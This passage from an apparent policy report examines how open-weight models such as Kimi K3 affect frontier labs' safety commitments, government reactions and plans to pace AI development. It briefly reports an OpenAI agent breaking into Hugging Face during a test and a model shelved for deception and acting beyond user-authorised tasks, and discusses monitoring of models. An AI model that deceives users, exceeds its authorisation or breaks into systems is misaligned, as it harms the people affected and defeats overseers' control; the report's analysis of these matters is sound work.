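No leading closed lab appears to have promised faster releases or cut prices because of K3. The labs' most visible reactions were political, such as signing a letter, which does not speed up research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the industry's campaign for open weights to the shock of K3's debut. According to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), OpenAI was not among the first to sign the letter, but joined after Altman had supported it on X. Amazon's Ergo came out four and a half months after K3 went on sale, but Amazon may well have begun work on a model of that size before K3 was available.

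OpenAI slowed down in the weeks after K3's launch. In July, one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. The company then found early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also began monitoring models' activity much more closely, which added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI wrote that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

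These measures slowed training itself, so they probably delayed the frontier and not just the public frontier. OpenAI took them while K3, a cheap near-frontier model, was free to download. K3 may still have put pressure on OpenAI, which might have paused for longer without it, but a serious accident outweighed whatever pressure there was.

### What the safety policies allow

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written into their safety policies how competitors may affect their precautions.

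OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires strong safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in areas such as hacking or biology and chemistry. OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

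Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it, and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from AI. OpenAI reasons that safeguards on one model prevent less harm if attackers can get the same help from another. This reasoning applies especially well to open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards and developers can't undo a release.

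So openness, and not only competition, could give OpenAI grounds to be less careful. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer would mean little if that developer had no working safeguards. The remaining protection would be OpenAI's own judgement that overall risk had not risen. Still, the clause concerns only capabilities that the other model also has. Open-weight models usually trail by several months, so the clause gives OpenAI no grounds to weaken safeguards on its newest model's capabilities that open-weight models lack.

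OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause in response to an open-weight model. The clause requires a public announcement, so the lack of one is fairly good evidence, unless OpenAI broke its own rules. It may have had the opportunity, because it began treating some of its own models as High in biology in July 2025, and open-weight models have since passed the general capability of the closed models of that time.

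#### Anthropic's conditional delays

Anthropic's policy has changed more. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the first version, from 2023, in which the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark PC Gamer also quoted.

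This is the clearest written case of competition loosening a safety commitment at a leading lab. But Anthropic did not blame open-weight developers in particular, and its closest competitors at the time, OpenAI and Google, sold closed models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, explains the worry. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The policy now contains two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors:

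- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will have one very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

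"Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI's help with research had doubled the pace of AI progress. Any close follower, open-weight or closed, could end the promise that depends on a lead. Openness matters more for the other promise, which no longer holds if even one competitor cannot make the safety argument. Open-weight developers would find that argument much harder to make, because users can strip out their models' safeguards.

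These conditions became important on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. If a model that does meet it is imminent, whether Anthropic has promised to delay depends on how close its competitors are. OpenAI alone was probably close enough to rule out "clear evidence" of a safe lead, whatever open-weight developers were doing.

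Anthropic nevertheless announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This was less than four weeks after Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The policy allows more caution than it requires, so the pause doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic thought either condition applied. Pausing general release also doesn't by itself stop a lab from training stronger models and using them internally.

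Outsiders learn less from Anthropic's silence than from OpenAI's, because Anthropic's promises lapse when their conditions fail and the company doesn't have to announce it.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with staying within the tasks users had authorised.

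OpenAI was under considerable pressure to release the model. Kimi K3's weights had been public for two months, and on 23 October Moonshot AI began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored above OpenAI's best released model on the main index from Artificial Analysis. OpenAI didn't release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, until mid-November, when K3.1 Pro's weights were already public too. So for a few weeks OpenAI let its best released model trail one that would soon be free to download.

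This is strong evidence against the claim that a lab with close open-weight followers cannot risk waiting. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that such followers make labs somewhat less careful. A lab that holds back a model after it clearly fails its tests may still have chosen shorter or easier tests. Outsiders usually hear about a cancelled launch, but they seldom find out which tests a lab skipped.

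OpenAI also had business reasons to hold the model back. Companies would not want to give their files and passwords to an agent that deceives them, and OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face break-in. It could still sell GPT-6.1 Sol, at the same price as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it kept competing in the part of the market where open-weight models threatened it most.

OpenAI's decision not to release Astra is at least as informative about competition from closed labs as about competition from open releases. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI at the time and was a more dangerous rival than Moonshot AI for the best-paying customers. If competition from Anthropic did not push OpenAI into releasing Astra, the additional pressure from Moonshot AI's open weights was unlikely to.

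### How governments reacted

A government that fears a rival can speed up its own country's AI development or try to slow the rival's, and the American government has done some of both.

A week after DeepSeek published R1, President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Elsewhere, the first restrictions came from concerns about where users' data would go, and had little to do with capability or open weights. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a block on DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and Australia removed it from government devices in February. These concerns about data apply to the service DeepSeek runs, not to a copy of the weights on a hospital's own computers.

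The White House responded to openness more directly in its AI action plan of July 2025, which encouraged American developers to publish open-weight models on the grounds that these could become global standards. Under this policy, the United States competes over whose models people use. That could keep more American developers in business, but it doesn't require any of them to advance the frontier.

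#### The American debate over Chinese models

K3 prompted calls to restrict Chinese models. On 21 July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". According to Fedasiuk, Bessent said officials were finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of building a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while avoiding detection. PPC Land reports that parts of the administration were also considering restricting Chinese open-weight models. Some officials and commentators wanted to keep these models out of American infrastructure altogether.

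All of this happened before 27 July, while K3 was still closed. For eleven days it was a strong Chinese model that people could use only through Moonshot AI's service, and in that time it prompted threats of sanctions and an industry campaign. Reactions to a model that was going to stay closed might have differed, because everyone expected K3's weights to follow. But Bessent and Kratsios complained about copying, and the same complaint would apply to a company that copied Claude and never published its weights.

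The policy on distillation also predates K3. A White House memorandum of April 2026 had already called the large-scale campaigns against American models "adversarial", and the joint advisory from three security agencies followed in September. Fedasiuk would punish only the fraud and not distillation itself, because the whole industry uses it. Such a measure could apply to both open and closed developers. If it worked, it would lengthen the lag and give American labs less reason to hurry.

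Openness mattered more in the opposition to a ban. Many American companies run Chinese models on their own or rented computers, and would have lost models they already relied on. Supporters of open weights also pointed to the Hugging Face break-in. Closed models had refused to help the site's defenders because they could not distinguish the defenders from the attackers, so the defenders used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Nvidia cited the episode when it announced a coalition to develop open technology.

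Anthropic's Amodei thought a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would do little for security, since the people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He most feared a hostile government having a stronger model, whether or not the model was published. OpenAI likewise wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. On this reasoning, a government should worry as much about a closed Chinese model as about an open one of the same strength.

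In June, the US Commerce Department also restricted a closed model, Claude Fable 5, which took it off the market for a time. The threats against K3 had not taken that model off the market by the time its weights came out.

#### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would exempt technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. It would cover companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

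The exemption makes sense because controls can't retrieve a file that anyone can download. It may also help Chinese companies that rely on open weights to win foreign users. But even simpler licensing requires official approval. If officials in Beijing apply it to new model weights, they could approve releases that trail the frontier and refuse one that would lead it. Chinese open releases would then continue to spread capabilities that others had already reached, and the government would keep any breakthrough for itself.

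These reactions suggest that the American government responds mainly to how capable a rival's models are and how it believes the rival built them. Openness seems to affect who would suffer from a restriction and whether it could work. The draft Chinese rules are more lenient toward published technology, whereas one would expect them to be stricter if its release were what alarmed Beijing.

Governments that are far behind might react differently, because free weights could make entering the race seem realistic. In 2025, Singapore's national AI programme built a version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, after using models from Meta and Google for earlier versions. This saved the programme the cost of pre-training a large model, but it used the saving to serve Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese speakers better rather than to compete with Anthropic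 or OpenAI.

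## What open-weight followers mean for a plan to slow the frontier

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the leading labs to deliberately improve their models more slowly, which people in the field call pacing. Whether they can do this without losing too much of their lead depends partly on whether open-weight followers would slow down too or use the time to catch up.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if labs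 spent it making models behave as intended.

Under pacing as he defines it, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan starts with evaluators inside the labs. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

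Chinese followers could continue at full speed until that last step succeeded. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei therefore argues that democracies can slow only by as much as the lead American companies hold over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead.

That limit is hard to reconcile with an extra year or two. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and most estimates from 2026 put them three to seven months behind. To get a year or more, the United States would need a longer lead, followers that slow down too, or an agreement with China.

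His November essay more modestly proposes making labs wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Delays of that length would roughly fit within the followers' current lag behind the frontier, even if the followers didn't slow at all. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which Lifland expects to delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company keeps it up.

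Amodei addressed followers in November, writing that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises the rest of Amodei's answer as saying that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three export-control bills, in addition to the crackdown on distillation that he asked for in July.

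If distillation helps Chinese developers as much as he thinks, a slower American frontier would also slow the Chinese labs, and his September limit would be too strict. *America First*, an essay from summer 2026, points out that some people who fear China would overtake a slower America also say that Chinese progress comes from copying American models. If they are right about the copying, the essay suggests, the United States might be able to set the pace for the whole world without a treaty, though it admits that this is speculation.

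### Why today's lag is the wrong number

In their LessWrong post of 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that knowing how many months Chinese models lag behind doesn't help in planning a slowdown. They ask how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down without a deal with China. To answer that, they divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, based on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, including through distillation and smuggled chips. The same lag can result from very different mixtures of the two.

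The following illustration makes their point exact. Its numbers are invented. Suppose the frontier improves by g points a month on some scale of capability, and a follower improves by

a + b × gap

points a month. Here a is what the follower would gain with nothing to copy, and b × gap is what it gains by learning from the models ahead of it. When the gap is large, there is more to copy. The gap stops changing once the follower moves as fast as the frontier, which happens at

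gap = (g − a) / b

If g is 2, a pure copier with a = 0 and b = 1/4 settles 8 points behind. A mixed follower with a = 1 and b = 1/8 also settles 8 points behind, but makes half of its progress on its own. At 2 points a month, both lag by four months, so nobody could tell them apart by measuring the lag.

Now suppose the leaders halve their speed, so that g is 1. The copier's gap settles at 4 points, which at the slower speed is still a four-month lag. The mixed follower's gap closes, because that follower can gain a point a month without any help. If s is the value the formula gives for the new speed, the gap after t months is

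s + (8 − s) e^(−bt)

The table shows this gap in points when leaders halve their speed and when they stop completely. Once the mixed follower is ahead, it has nothing left to copy, so it gains only the one point a month from its own work.

| Months | Half speed, copier | Half speed, mixed follower | Full halt, copier | Full halt, mixed follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
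| 6 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 1.8 | Ahead by 0.5 |
| 12 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | Ahead by 6.5 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 0.4 | Under 0.1 | Ahead by 18.5 |

After a three-month halt, the two followers are less than a point apart, far too little for current benchmarks to detect reliably. A lab that paused briefly and saw its lead shrink would therefore learn almost nothing about which kind of follower it had. The difference would be easier to see after a year at half speed, and obvious after a year's halt.

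In this model, the leaders can keep some lead forever as long as they move faster than a, the follower's own pace. b affects how large the lead is and how quickly it shrinks. Amodei's limit is exactly right for a follower that gains 2 points a month whatever the leaders do (a = 2 and b = 0), since a four-month halt would use up a four-month lead. If the leaders stop, the mixed follower catches up in about five and a half months, while the copier never fully catches up.

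### How fast followers could go on their own

Chinese developers make some progress without copying. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published original methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that labs with little computing power can stay close to the frontier by using it more efficiently. Chinese developers need that efficiency, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

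*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, gives figures for a rough estimate of a. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about 9 to 1. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. The speed advantage is much smaller because labs can't split research perfectly into parallel pieces.

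By this estimate, the Chinese lab's own pace would be a little over half of the American lab's full speed. In the illustration, that makes *a* about 1.05, almost the same as for the mixed follower. American labs could then slow to somewhat more than half speed and keep a lead, but they would eventually lose it if they went much slower. This is a rough estimate for one pair of labs, so the true limit could easily be much higher or lower.

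China could raise a by putting more of its chips into a single project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that America and China both divide their chips among many companies and uses. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. It assumes that America has five times as much as China, so all of China's chips would be at most about a sixth of the world total, roughly what Google has. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that China can give a few priority projects enough computing power to train competitive models, but can't support many such projects at once or run the resulting models as widely.

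That may become harder as training runs grow. RAND estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, an analysis that Anthropic cites puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If these estimates are right, Chinese labs will depend heavily on foreign chips to maintain their own pace.

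Tilmanr and Schaeffer count smuggled chips as part of what China derives from the United States. But the chips belong in the equation's term *a*, because they work just as well when the frontier stands still. The same is true of an American model that Chinese researchers already use to write code. So a large American contribution doesn't guarantee that followers would slow down when the frontier does. They would slow down only if the help they get shrinks as the gap closes, as it does with distillation.

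The frontier's recent acceleration is a weak test of the two cases. In the illustration, doubling the frontier's speed from 2 to 4 leaves the copier's lag at four months but lengthens the mixed follower's to six. OpenAI's models improved about one and a half times as fast after August 2025 as in the months before, while Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag rose only slightly. Given the errors in those estimates, a rise that small is consistent with either kind of follower. The followers may also have sped up, since they too can use AI in their research.

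### What limits on distillation would change

Limits on distillation would mainly lower b. In the illustration, halving b doubles each follower's gap from 8 points to 16, which lengthens its lag from four months to eight. But removing the mixed follower's own progress, so that a falls from 1 to 0 while b stays at 1/8, also gives it an eight-month lag.

If the frontier slowed to half speed, only one of these two eight-month leads would last. The follower with a = 0 and b = 1/8 would settle 8 points behind, which is still eight months. The follower with a = 1 and b = 1/16 would catch up, though more slowly. Limits on chips reduce what followers can do on their own, so they should support a long slowdown better than limits on distillation that lengthen today's lag by the same amount.

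Limits on distillation would still delay followers. If they halved b on the day the leaders slowed to half speed, the mixed follower would be 3.8 points behind after a year, compared with 1.8 without the limits. If followers turn out to be mostly copiers, the limits could double their lag and keep it doubled.

Estimates of what the limits could achieve vary. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) estimates that Chinese labs could lag by up to nine months under pressure from export controls and a distillation crackdown. Anthropic suggests in a 2026 paper that closing export-control loopholes and stopping distillation might together secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is about the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, so his September plan may rely on these measures succeeding. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from both measures.

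Chinese developers would try to get around new limits. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The documents show increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output, partly to make up for tighter limits on chips. Controls that lower a may therefore lead followers to work harder to raise b.

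American labs could also leave followers less to copy by holding back their best models. *America First* suggests that they could slow their public releases without slowing their internal progress nearly as much, and so preserve their lead. This would work well against followers that copy, but it would do little about Amodei's worry that AI is speeding up its own development, because that happens inside the labs.

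### What public weights add

The illustration applies equally to a follower that keeps its weights private. Openness matters because it gives every other follower the same starting point.

Suppose the leaders have stopped, and a company with plenty of chips is 20 points behind them. It can gain a point a month on its own, so it needs 20 months to catch up. If another follower publishes the weights of a model 8 points behind the frontier, the company can continue from there and catch up in 8 months. If that model had stayed closed, only its developer could have started from it.

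How much frontier developers can safely slow down therefore depends on who could improve a published model fastest. It might be someone other than the model's developer, such as a government with more chips than Moonshot AI but a weaker model of its own. An agreement between the United States and China would then have to cover such governments too, or restrict which weights developers may publish.

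Open release also weakens limits on distillation. Anthropic can block accounts used to copy Claude, but once a model with the copied skills is published, Anthropic can't block others from distilling those skills from it. During a slowdown, American law could stop American companies from distilling the published model, but not companies elsewhere.

Few organisations now have both the chips and the expertise to take a downloaded model to the frontier, so the number of serious followers probably grows much less than the number of downloads. The number of serious followers could grow quickly if AI systems take over more of the research, since an organisation would then need fewer experts.

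Open weights let a lab that wants to slow down test a follower's model on its own computers, including on private benchmarks, and speed up again if the gap becomes too small. The lab can't do this with a model that a government keeps secret, which is the kind Amodei fears most.

### The objection that pacing hands the lead to rivals

In September, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argued that there are two ways to win the AI race: reach superintelligence first, or publish the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, because a slower America could lose the race to superintelligence, and rules that require an owner to be able to withdraw a model would prevent American companies from publishing weights. Meanwhile, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

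The point about withdrawal is correct, because nobody can recall published weights. But Amodei aims his proposals at frontier companies, and American open-weight models are well behind the frontier. A law with high enough thresholds could slow development of the strongest models without restricting models like Amazon's Ergo.

Parrack answers the other half of the objection by arguing that America's real advantage is its computing power, which is years ahead, rather than its research lead of a few months. The United States could limit the computing power its labs spend on research to, say, twice what China spends, and use the rest for safety, security and running finished models. Even if China reached parity, America could run about nine times as much AI. Pacing might not slow development much, because OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled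 release.

This is a good argument against the idea that any slowdown loses the race. It is less convincing if a somewhat better model can do things that no number of weaker ones can, such as find a way into the other side's weapons systems. It also depends on export controls preserving the 9 to 1 ratio.

Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, reverses the objection by arguing that a lab that races to build an automated AI researcher before it is secure may be building it for China. Small security companies have broken into leading labs within hours, so a hostile state could probably steal their best work. A theft would leave no lead to use for safety work. Parrack makes a similar point about distillation and stolen weights. In the illustration, theft would close the whole gap at once, regardless of the values of a and b. But slowing down does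 not by itself make a lab harder to rob, so this argument supports a slowdown only if the labs use the time to improve their security.

Lifland partly agrees with the objection. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far too short for that. But he concludes that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insists on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing, while also trying to slow China down. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In the illustration, Lifland's fallback is a speed just above a, but nobody has measured a.

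Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the lead is supposed to be in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories that use AI or better defences against hacking. We can infer little about any of these from a gap of a few points on an index.

He also warns that an overwhelming American lead might make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Fear of falling permanently behind could also lead them to concentrate their chips in one project. A slowdown might make that less likely by reducing the fear, or more likely by making catching up seem possible.
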